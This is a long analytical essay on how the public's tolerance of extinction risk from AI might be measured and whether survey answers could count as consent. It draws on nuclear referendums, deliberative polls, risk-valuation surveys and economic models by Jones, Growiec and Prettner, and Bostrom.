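Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization took the opposite approach and promised to build its deep repository for used reactor fuel only where the local community was willing. Two Ontario municipalities were still candidates in 2024. In April the township of Ignace polled its residents, and 77% of the 640 who voted were in favour. The council then declared the township a willing host. An agreement signed beforehand promised Ignace about 170 million Canadian dollars over roughly 80 years. In October the other candidate, South Bruce, approved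 hosting in a referendum with 51.2% in favour, a margin of 78 votes. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose traditional territory includes the Ignace site, voted in October or November to let the process continue, and the organization chose the Ignace site in November.

Large payments evidently did not stop either municipality from voting yes. But both had volunteered years earlier and could have withdrawn, so their residents were already unusually open to the idea. Their votes are weak evidence of how a randomly chosen town would vote.

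The boundary of the host community was again a problem. The Ignace site is about 40 kilometres from the town, and another nearby community, the Eagle Lake First Nation, went to court because the organization had not treated it as a host. Officials can at least try to list a repository's neighbours, but for a technology that might kill everyone, they would have to list the world's population.

### Three options in Sweden

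Sweden held a national referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. The vote was advisory, but the political parties treated it as binding. Voters had three options, and Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980* gives the results.

| Option | In substance | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phase out nuclear power at the end of the plants' lifetimes | 18.9% |
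| 2 | The same, with energy saving, protection for low-income households and more research on renewables | 39.1% |
| 3 | Stop expansion and close the six operating plants within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank | | 3.3% |

Options 1 and 2 made the same central promise, to phase out nuclear power as fast as jobs and welfare allowed, as Vattenfall's *The Chernobyl plant* explains. But both also meant finishing six more reactors first, and Nuclear Monitor's *25 Years ago* (2005) describes them as options to build six more. A voter could therefore choose to "phase out" nuclear power and also help to double the number of reactors.

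No option let voters keep nuclear power indefinitely, and options 1 and 2 differed mostly on social and energy policy. People could therefore interpret the result in several ways. About 97% of voters had chosen some kind of phase-out, and about 58% had chosen to finish the reactors and run them for their full lives. Option 2 had won, but only by 0.4 percentage points over the option to close all the reactors within ten years.

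Observers disagreed about what the result meant. Two days after the vote, The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power* (1980) saw a mixture of caution and prudence. In a bulletin that *Nuclear Monitor* later quoted, anti-nuclear campaigners warned that supporters of nuclear power had used the referendum as a political tool. *Themen08 Atomenergie* (2013), from the German direct-democracy group Mehr Demokratie, counted the result as a vote for phase-out because 60% to 80% of voters had rejected each option. That argument fails because someone who picks option 2 has not necessarily rejected option 1. The same reasoning would also imply that Swedes had rejected closing the plants within ten years.

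The county results show how much it mattered that the slower phase-out was split into two options. In Stockholm county, option 3 came first with 38.8%, even though 58.1% voted for one of the other two. A single slow option would presumably have won easily there, though it might have lost some voters who liked option 2 only for its social promises.

Sweden's parliament decided that the last reactor should close by 2010 but later reversed that decision, and the country was still running reactors long after that date. A referendum may bind politicians for a while, but this one was ambiguous enough for later governments to interpret it as they wanted.

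Austria's 1978 referendum was simpler than Sweden's. Voters decided whether to switch on one finished nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf. 50.5% said no, and the plant never opened. The margin was tiny, but the result needed no interpretation. A referendum on AI would be closer to Austria's if voters decided whether to permit one specified system, and closer to Sweden's if they decided how "carefully" to develop AI.

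Neither country's ballot mentioned a probability. A Swede who voted for option 2 might have thought a serious accident was almost impossible, or fairly likely but worth risking for the electricity. The votes gave governments permission to do certain things but didn't show how much risk anyone tolerated.

### How a deliberative poll works

Voters in a referendum don't have to learn anything before they vote. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. It usually works like this:

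1. Researchers interview a random sample of the population about the issue.
2. They invite people from the sample to an event, typically lasting a weekend, and cover their costs. They can check whether those who come differ from those who stay at home, because they have already interviewed both.
3. Participants receive a briefing booklet that sets out the main arguments. An advisory group with opposing views checks it for balance.
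4. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, to which the organizers assign them at random. A moderator keeps anyone from dominating, and each group agrees on questions to ask.
5. Panels of experts or politicians who disagree with each other answer those questions in front of everyone.
6. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private. They don't have to reach a consensus.

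The main result is the change between the two sets of answers. A control group that answers both questionnaires but does not attend the event helps show whether the event caused the change or opinion was moving anyway.

This design addresses two of the problems with ordinary polls. Random sampling keeps enthusiasts from dominating the panel, and several days of discussion give people who would otherwise make up an answer on the spot a chance to form a real view. Discussion doesn't make them experts, though, and they still rely on the booklet and the experts for information.

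### The Shin-Gori panel

South Korea used a version of this method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on cancelling them, but they were nearly 30% complete when he took office. The government suspended construction and promised to respect the verdict of a citizens' panel.

The committee in charge surveyed 20,006 people by telephone and selected 500 of those willing to take part, so that the group matched the population by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Of these, 471 stayed to the end. They attended an orientation, studied a briefing book and online lectures for about a month, and met for three days in October to hear both sides and discuss the issue in small groups. The committee asked for their views at several points.

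| Stage | Resume construction | Stop construction | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the three-day meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

When the panel had to choose one or the other, 59.5% wanted to resume construction and 40.5% wanted to stop. As undecided people made up their minds, support for resuming rose by 20.6 points and support for stopping rose by 11.8. These are net changes, so they don't show how many people switched sides.

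When asked about energy policy in general, 53.2% of the panel wanted South Korea to reduce its reliance on nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it the same and 9.7% wanted to expand it. Panelists could consistently support both finishing the partly built reactors and reducing reliance on nuclear power, because abandoning those reactors would waste money already spent, while not starting new ones would not. If the government had asked only the general question, it could have cancelled the reactors and said that the public agreed.

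The government accepted both answers. It resumed construction within days and kept its plan to build no further reactors. The next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, dropped that plan in 2022 without convening another panel.

This is about as close as any government has come to letting an informed random sample decide whether to take a technological risk. Nearly everyone stayed, most of the undecided reached a view, and the losing side largely accepted the result. But the committee told participants about reactors with decades of operating records, and South Korea already had more than 20, so participants were deciding whether to add two more of something familiar. They also didn't have to say what probability of an accident they would accept.

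### Whether discussion removes framing effects

Druckman's experiments suggested that hearing the other side shrinks framing effects. A 2003 study by Druckman and Kjersten Nelson shows that discussion alone is not enough. Participants read one of two articles about limits on campaign spending, which presented the issue as a matter of either free speech or special interests. The usual framing effect appeared among people who did not discuss the issue and among those who discussed it only with others who had read the same article. The effect disappeared in groups that included readers of both articles.

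Discussion among people who already agree can make their views more extreme. In 2005 researchers asked residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex unions with others from their own city. Afterward, the liberal groups were more liberal, the conservative groups were more conservative, and members of each group disagreed less with one another. The groups had no balanced booklet, moderators or competing experts. Deliberative polls provide these partly to prevent such shifts.

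However, mixed groups help only if their members start with competing frames. In a deliberative poll everybody reads the same booklet, so a slant in it would reach every group and nobody would be there to correct it. This is why stakeholders fight so hard over briefing material. At Shin-Gori, supporters and opponents of the reactors each supplied their own case and argued over what the other side could say and who could say it.

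A booklet on extinction risk from AI would be harder to agree on. It would presumably have to give some probability, and the superforecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament never agreed on one. A booklet could print both groups' figures, but that would imply that sensible answers lie between the two. It would also have to use either percentages or "1 in X", and the choice could change readers' estimates.

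Researchers could test how much the booklet's wording matters by writing two versions that describe the same evidence differently and giving each to half of the groups. If the two halves began with different views and then converged, deliberation would be correcting for the framing. If their views still differed after a weekend of discussion, the organizers would in effect be choosing the result when they wrote the booklet. Researchers can't tell which is happening from a single panel, however carefully its members deliberate.

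### Asking the public about AI

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project ran one of the first large attempts to put public input in front of an AI company. It recruited a sample of 1,000 Americans that matched the population by age, sex, income and region (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the findings and respond to them. The recruiters told participants that the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies.

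Participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public. They saw two endings at a time, chose the one they preferred, and could add their own. The software scored each ending by how often participants chose it. Endings about oversight, understanding and governance scored highest on average, ahead of those about any specific kind of harm. Of the 136 endings, the top one was about making sure people understand AI systems and don't rely too much on something they don't understand. The bottom one called for getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild".

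The organizers wrote 92 of the 136 statements. They don't seem to have steered the top of the ranking, since participants wrote all five of the highest-scoring statements. But the organizers also removed statements they thought nobody could act on, such as one saying humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". The opening sentence assumed that AI would go ahead and asked only how to make it safe. With statements opposing AI removed as well, the process could not measure how many people would rather AI did not go ahead.

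That was reasonable for a project meant to help OpenAI decide which harms to test for. But it means the result isn't evidence that Americans accept AI on condition that someone regulates it. The process also involved little deliberation in Fishkin's sense, since most participants voted alone on pairs of statements and only six joined a discussion with OpenAI.

Later forums have involved more discussion but similar kinds of questions. In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched a forum with Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and other companies on how AI agents should behave, for example when they act on a user's behalf. Companies can quickly use the answers to such questions, but they have much less reason to pay for a panel that might tell them to stop.

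### An evening at Harvard

Attendees of the Harvard event in March 2026 did answer questions about extinction, and the same people answered before and after. The event was a public talk by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

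About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Among those 89, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people did not change their answer. Another 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

People who knew least about the subject moved most:

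| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Newcomers may have shifted because they had just heard good arguments for the first time, or because they had heard mainly one side and could not yet see what was wrong with it. The table is consistent with both explanations. The experts' small shift in the other direction comes from two people, too few to show which explanation is right.

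The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and was already far more worried than the general public. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Half of the attendees did not complete both surveys, and those who did may have been the keenest. The study had no control group, and some people may have raised their answers to be polite to the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The study is useful evidence that an hour can change some people's estimates, but very weak evidence of what a random sample would conclude after hearing both sides at equal length.

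The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Suppose someone puts the risk at 70% on that assumption and at 10% if governments intervene, and thinks intervention is as likely as not. They would answer 70%, although their overall estimate is 40%. The event included an hour on how likely a catastrophe is, but nobody asked participants what chance of one they would accept.

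## Surveys and calculations that trade extinction risk against benefits

Economists and health researchers ask people what risks they would accept from ordinary dangers such as car crashes and surgery. They mostly use willingness-to-pay questions, choices between packages and the standard gamble, and a pollster could adapt any of these to ask about extinction.

### Three ways to ask about a trade-off

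A willingness-to-pay question asks how much money someone would give up for a smaller risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $580 for a device that lowers their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $5.8 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses such values to judge whether regulations are worth their cost. According to EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), the agency's draft guidelines recommended $5.8 million, based on 26 studies. Most examined accidents at work, and the rest were surveys.

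These payments give an exchange rate between money and small risks, but the rate doesn't hold for large ones. If removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $5.80 to each person, then at the same rate removing a 10% chance would be worth $580,000, which few people could pay. The rate also doesn't identify a level of risk that people would refuse.

Choices between packages avoid asking people to name a number. One package might bring cures for most cancers in 10 years with a 1% chance of extinction, and another might bring them in 30 years with a 0.1% chance. Researchers vary the figures at random, as Lundgren and Tallberg varied their regulatory proposals, and then look for the scores that best predict what people choose. A simple version is

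V = b × (years sooner) − r × (percentage points of extinction risk)

where the odds of choosing package A over package B are exp(V_A − V_B). If b came out at 0.05 and r at 1, getting the cures 20 years sooner would make up for one percentage point of risk. The faster package above adds only 0.9 points, so slightly more than half of people would choose it.

The designers still influence the result by choosing which risks to offer. If the safest package carries a 0.1% chance of extinction, someone whose limit is one in a million can't express that limit unless the survey lets them reject both packages. The formula treats a rise in risk from 0% to 1% as no worse than a rise from 10% to 11%, and many people would disagree.

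The standard gamble comes closest to asking people what risk they will tolerate. An interviewer asks a patient to imagine a treatment that would restore full health but might kill them at once. If the patient would accept a 1% risk of death, the interviewer raises it until the patient refuses. Anchoring is an obvious danger, because patients may give a different limit if the interviewer starts at 50% and works down than if the interviewer starts at one in a million and works up.

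### The limit that follows from the benefit

Someone who answers a standard gamble consistently will stop at the point where the gamble is exactly as good as staying put. Let u(now) be the value of their life as it is, u(new) its value if the gamble succeeds, and zero the value of being dead. At the limit p\*,

(1 − p\*) × u(new) + p\* × 0 = u(now)

which rearranges to

p\* = 1 − u(now)/u(new)

For someone with 40 years left who values every year equally, p\* is 1 − 40/42, or about 4.8%, if success would extend their remaining life to 42 years. If success would extend it to 1,000 years, p\* is 1 − 40/1,000, or 96%.

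| Years left if the gamble succeeds | p\* if every year counts equally | p\* if future years count 3% less per year |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 60 | 33% | 16% |
| 80 | 50% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 30% |

The description of the benefit therefore strongly influences the answer. Without using misleading wording, a company could make the public appear to tolerate a high risk by commissioning a survey in which the benefit is a thousand years of life, and a campaign group could make the public appear to tolerate only a low risk by offering slightly better cancer drugs instead. How people value the distant future also has a large effect, but mainly when the benefit is very large.

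The "every year counts equally" column probably doesn't describe how real people choose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) doubts that many people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with a $10,000 bonus for winning. Without the bonus, this is the gamble in the 80-year row, where someone who counted years equally would be indifferent.

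The formula also treats extinction as if it were only the respondent's own death. Suppose someone thinks that the loss of everyone else, and of the human future, is as bad as losing a further E years of their own life. The limit becomes

p\* = (u(new) − u(now)) / (u(new) + E)

Someone who is offered 1,000 years of life but accepts at most a 1% risk of extinction must put E at about 95,000 years. That value can be reasonable, because it is less than 100 lifetimes of 1,000 years and extinction would kill 8 billion people. A limit of 1% can be consistent, and so can a limit of 96%, depending on how much the person cares about other people.

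### Payments that barely respond to the size of the risk

For small risks, the theory predicts that someone will pay about twice as much for a reduction that is twice as large. James Hammitt and John Graham of Harvard reviewed the surveys in 1999 and found that most were poorly designed to check this. In their own telephone surveys, the amount people said they would pay generally rose by much less than the theory predicts. Telling people that a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000 is like 105 minutes in a year did not make their answers more sensitive to the size of the reduction.

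This makes the resulting values close to arbitrary. If people would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and also $100 to remove half that risk, a researcher can report that they value a statistical life at $1 million or $2 million, depending on which question the survey included. The same thing happens when people are asked what they would pay to protect wildlife. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

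Visual aids can help people respond to differences in the size of a risk reduction. In the EPA volume, Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham describe a survey about paying for a side-impact airbag. Some people considered an airbag that cut the yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others considered one that cut it from 2.0 to 1.5. Each person received by post a logarithmic scale of risks, a linear scale, a sheet with 25,000 dots, or no visual aid. The preliminary paper covered 1,104 completed interviews. In the final version, published in 2001, people who had the dots or the logarithmic scale gave answers that fitted the theory reasonably well, while those without a visual aid hardly responded to the difference in risk reduction.

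That is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask about extinction, although the airbag risks were much larger than one in a million, a risk that would take 40 of those sheets to show. The scales also listed other dangers for comparison, such as lightning and fire. People may have used these to understand the risk or just to choose an answer that looked reasonable, as they may have with the Forecasting Research Institute's list of rare events.

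### Imaginary money and refusals to trade

People tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared stated and actual payments across 28 studies. The median stated payment was 1.35 times the actual one, but in some studies it was many times higher. Researchers can correct for this bias when they also have data on real payments. Nobody can run a real extinction gamble, so we wouldn't know how large the bias was, or whether respondents were exaggerating their courage or their caution.

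Answers also depend on whether people are asked to pay for safety or to accept compensation for giving it up. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people demanded on average about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Asking people what they would pay to avoid a risk of extinction assumes that they already face it, whereas asking what benefit would make them accept the risk treats safety as something they already have. The second question fits the case of an AI company that wants to add a new risk, and we should expect it to produce much more cautious answers than the first.

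Some people refuse to trade at all. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca wrote in 1997 about "protected values", which people say they would not give up for any benefit, however large. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that even considering such a trade can cause offence. In one experiment, people read about a hospital director who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital $1 million. They thought worse of a director who took a long time to decide, even if he eventually saved the child.

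A survey on extinction would surely get many refusals of this kind, and the researchers would have to decide whether to include them. If just over half of respondents reject every probability and the rest say 5%, the median limit is zero with the refusers included and 5% without them. Some refusals may be less absolute than they sound. Baron later found that people often relaxed a protected value once they had to think of exceptions, or when the harm was small and unlikely. Other refusals will be sincere, and excluding those would make the public seem more tolerant of the risk than it is.

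### What a credible survey would need

The most influential rules for these surveys came out of an oil spill. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues surveyed Americans for the state and put the value they had lost at $2.8 billion, although most of them would never visit the area. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then asked a panel led by two Nobel-winning economists, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether such figures were reliable enough to use. In 1993 the panel said that they could be a starting point for a court, provided that the survey met strict conditions:

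- Researchers draw a random sample, keep refusals low and preferably interview people face to face.
- They test the questionnaire beforehand and describe the programme accurately.
- They ask what people would pay, not what they would accept as compensation, because this gives more conservative figures.
- The question takes the form of a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost, with an option not to answer.
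- Interviewers remind people that the money has to come from somewhere and that there are other things to spend it on.
- They check that people understood the question, and ask why they voted as they did.
- The answers respond adequately to the size of the benefit.

The voting format would work well for questions about extinction risk. Researchers could ask each person whether they would permit a system with one stated chance of causing extinction, and vary that chance from one in a billion to 10% across the sample. The share voting yes at each level would show roughly how much risk people will accept, and respondents would not have to come up with a number themselves. The preference for asking what people would pay fits extinction risk badly, because that is the wrong question. Giving respondents an accurate description would be even harder, since experts disagree about what the AI system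 would do.

The economist Jerry Hausman thought that two more decades of research had not made the method reliable. His 2012 article, subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless", cited three problems: people overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical, they ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers change too little with the size of the benefit. He preferred having no number to having one from such a survey. Carson and other economists disagreed, arguing that careful surveys pass tests for these problems and that governments often count a benefit as zero if it has no number. The car safety surveys that used visual aids support Carson's side. On extinction, Hausman's position looks stronger, because there are no real choices to check the answers against.

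### Jones's planner

Some researchers have calculated a limit instead of asking people for one. They use the same indifference condition but choose the values themselves, usually from the standpoint of a benevolent social planner.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares a future without AI, in which consumption grows by 2% a year, with one in which AI raises growth to 10% but brings a one-off chance that everybody dies. How much risk is worth accepting depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, while at 2 or 3 well-being has an upper limit.

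| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Each figure is the highest chance of extinction at which the planner would still use AI. Even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling when risk aversion is 2. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an American consumes in a year ($250,000 against $40,000), which puts well-being today at 6 out of a maximum of 7. The indifference condition then gives a limit of 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain from 6 to 7 anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%.

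Longer lives make much more difference than greater wealth. In the last column, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of the extra century, because each added year is worth as much as an earlier one. People could therefore reasonably set a much higher limit on risk in a survey that offers medical progress than in one that offers wealth.

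Jones also shows that a small change in the annual risk can reverse the decision. In a simpler model, society chooses how long to run the AI, and each year of use brings 10% growth and some chance of extinction. With risk aversion at 1 and a 1% chance of extinction per year, society runs the AI for 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer and accepts a total risk of about a third. At 2% per year, society never switches it on. Jones says that both percentages are made up to show how the model works.

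The planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones recognizes that many people would see a difference, and that their limits might be lower. The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people because they have more to gain from growth, so even a perfect calculation wouldn't produce one limit for a whole society. The calculation also shares some of the problems of surveys. The $250,000 comes from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, and researchers estimate such values from wages in dangerous jobs and from willingness-to-pay questions, which involve small risks to individuals.

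### A limit of 45%, or of 1 in 87,000

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses the same approach with faster growth. In their main example, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner counts future well-being 3% less for each year of delay.

| Risk aversion | Highest tolerated chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
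| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (used in the main example) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.00115%, or about 1 in 87,000 |

Raising the value from 1 to 2 lowers the limit by a factor of about 39,000, and Growiec and Prettner consider both values reasonable given the research. They warn that nobody knows whether a value estimated from how people save and spend also describes how they feel about extinction.

At a risk aversion of 2, their limit is also some 4,000 times lower than the 4.9% that Jones found, even though they assume faster growth. Most of this gap comes from their assumption about how well off people already are. They set the value of life at zero for someone who consumes the bare minimum for survival, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. The 47,000 looks like a yearly income in dollars, which would make the minimum one dollar a year. With risk aversion at 1.5,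 well-being is already at 99.5% of its ceiling, so AI can add almost nothing. If people consumed 50 times the minimum, which seems more realistic, the same formula would give a limit of about 9% instead of 0.28%. The paper's conclusion that AI must be "almost" completely safe depends heavily on this assumption.

Discounting also means that the planner in the main example would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as this happened at least 196 years from now. Few people seem likely to agree to that. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date is worth about 0.28% of the total, the same as the risk of immediate extinction that the planner would tolerate.

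Growiec and Prettner also calculate willingness to pay. With risk aversion at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction from a future with AI. Growth of 30% a year would make up that loss in about seven years, so it is less drastic than it sounds. Yet the same planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction rather than have no AI. Someone with entirely consistent preferences can therefore look reckless or extremely careful, depending on whether they are asked what risk they would accept or what they would pay to remove it.

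### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die of something. The simplest version of the argument assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it then increases life expectancy if

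(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any chance of extinction below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The choice in this calculation is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk, and the results are very different. Suppose the yearly death rate is m₀ today (2.5%) and m₁ after a successful launch (0.07%), and the risk of extinction falls at a continuous rate r. People then live longest on average if the launch happens when the risk has come down to

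(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the highest risk worth accepting without further delay is about 19%. If it halves the risk each year, the limit is 3.4%. At the slower rate, someone who faced a 20% risk would wait about eight months, and someone who faced a 50% risk would wait more than nine years.

A survey that offered only "now or never" could therefore record a limit of 97% for a person who would wait for a risk of 3.4% if they could. Many people who argue about AI risk seem to be picturing different alternatives. Bostrom's more detailed models mostly favour moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he says the models alone don't support any particular policy.

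These calculations count only people who are alive now, a restriction Bostrom chose deliberately, leaving future generations for later work. On his own estimates of how many people could live in the future, their interests would far outweigh everything else in the calculation. The simple model also adds up individual life expectancies regardless of how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction could be replaced by the expected share of people who die. One reader concluded that, under this model, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be about as good as doing nothing.

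### Häggström's objection

Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future people, and that it measures only how long and how well living people would live, when most people want other things as well. Häggström expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would think the question was crazy. A defender of the calculation could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström regards overruling them on this as an unacceptable kind of paternalism, and finds it shocking that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

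Bostrom acknowledges that people's stated preferences may differ from what the models imply, because people may have different beliefs about the risk, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or misunderstand their own interests. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader objected that life-years leave out wishes such as wanting the world not to end. The person who replied agreed that people have such wishes and defended the calculation as one part of a more complicated ethics.

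Häggström is right that a calculation of people's interests can't stand in for their answers. Bostrom's own paper cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in return for excellent health. The relatives and others who answered on their behalf systematically overestimated how much they would give up. If people misjudge what someone close to them would trade, an economic model is unlikely to be more accurate about 8 billion strangers.

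But Häggström is also guessing. One commenter on the post would accept a 1% risk for such a benefit and would seriously consider 20%. Neither Häggström nor the readers of a blog about AI risk are typical, so only a survey of a representative sample could settle the question.

### The question that nobody has asked

No representative survey seems to have asked people for the highest probability of human extinction from AI that they would accept for a stated benefit. The available figures are either personal, like Aaronson's Faust parameter, or calculated from models. The plane comparison in Axios doesn't show what risk people would accept for a benefit either, because passengers could take another plane or stay at home, and the comparison includes no benefit in return for the risk.

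In an open vote on the web, visitors imagine that experts know how to build superintelligence and are putting the decision to a global vote. If it is built, there is a 90% chance of a utopia in which all diseases are cured, people live as long as they like and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. It will be built only if a majority votes yes.

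The poll usefully states both a probability and a benefit, and it uses the yes-or-no format that the NOAA panel recommended. But its voters select themselves, and people who seek out a vote on superintelligence probably have unusual views about it. The page also quotes Hinton and others who put the danger at 10% to 20%, which could make 10% seem normal. A "yes" shows only that the voter would accept a risk of at least 10% for an extraordinarily generous benefit, while a "no" could come from someone who would accept 9% or no risk at all.

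A polling company could put a better version to a random sample for the price of an ordinary survey. It would vary the risk, the benefit and the alternative (no AI ever, or the same AI in 20 years with less risk), and give some people a visual aid. The most informative comparison might be between offering two extra years of life and offering 1,000. If people accepted much more risk for the longer life, their limits would reflect a weighing of risk against benefit. If they gave the same answer to both, they would probably mean that they don't want anyone to take the gamble, and the exact percentage they chose would have little meaning.

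## Whether a survey answer can count as consent

Suppose a polling company asks a random sample of the world's adults what probability of human extinction they would tolerate in return for cures for most diseases. Everyone understands the question, rewording it wouldn't change their answers, and the poll has no other measurement problems. Half of the sample name 1% or more, and half name less.

An AI company that cited this result and released a system with a 1% risk of extinction would be acting against the wishes of nearly three billion adults. Those who named 1% or more might object too, because saying what you would accept is different from accepting it. If you tell a neighbour that you would sell your house for $500,000, a buyer who turns up with the money still has no right to move in.

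### What a patient agrees to

Medicine has the most developed rules about consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient must be capable of making the decision, understand what the doctor has disclosed, and agree voluntarily. The patient agrees only to a particular act by a particular person, under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor examine him for cancer has not agreed to an operation. He can also withdraw his consent, even if he has given it many times.

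Even a perfect survey answer would lack much of what consent requires. A respondent who names 1% as a tolerable risk has not said which company may take it, with what system or under whose supervision. They might accept that risk from a public laboratory with independent inspectors and refuse it from a firm racing its competitors. A more detailed question could specify these conditions, but respondents still could not withdraw their agreement once a system had escaped human control.

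A person needs to understand less to refuse than to consent. The encyclopedia gives the example of a capable adult who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding. The patient is not properly informed, yet medical practice still forbids doctors to operate by force. If the same rule held for technology, a badly informed public could withhold consent but could not give it. A company could not then treat a survey of confused respondents as permission, but a large majority against the risk might still count as a refusal.

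The comparison between the public and a patient is imperfect. A patient who mistakenly refuses treatment mostly harms themselves, while a public that mistakenly refuses a safe technology also denies its benefits to people who want them. But wanting something badly does not create a right to it. A patient who demands the next available organ still has to wait in line, and someone who would gladly accept a 5% risk of extinction for a cure has no obvious right to impose that risk on others.

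### A veto for everyone or for nobody

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since a medical treatment typically involves only one patient. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in the same year that informed consent does not work for large projects, and Häggström uses the argument to discuss AI. If everyone affected has a veto, as a patient does, one objector can block any railway or power station, and technological progress stops. With anything less than a veto, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson would not call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

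The problem extends beyond railways. Hansson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk that under such a rule, any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there.

A veto limited to projects that could cause human extinction would face the same dilemma. Almost any action has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster, so the veto could block even railways unless it had a minimum probability below which it did not apply. Someone would have to choose that minimum, and the people exposed could disagree about it, just as they disagree about what risk to tolerate.

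The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar problem in 1974. If causing a harm would violate someone's rights, how small a chance of that harm would also violate them? Nozick doubted that any cut-off would be credible to people who believe that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Still, a veto that applied only above a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be far more practical than a veto over everything, because it would exempt nearly all ordinary engineering.

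Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though society may sometimes override it. He would allow a risk if it belongs to a fair system of exchanged risks and benefits that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, a driver endangers her neighbours, but they may drive too and endanger her, and everyone gets around faster.

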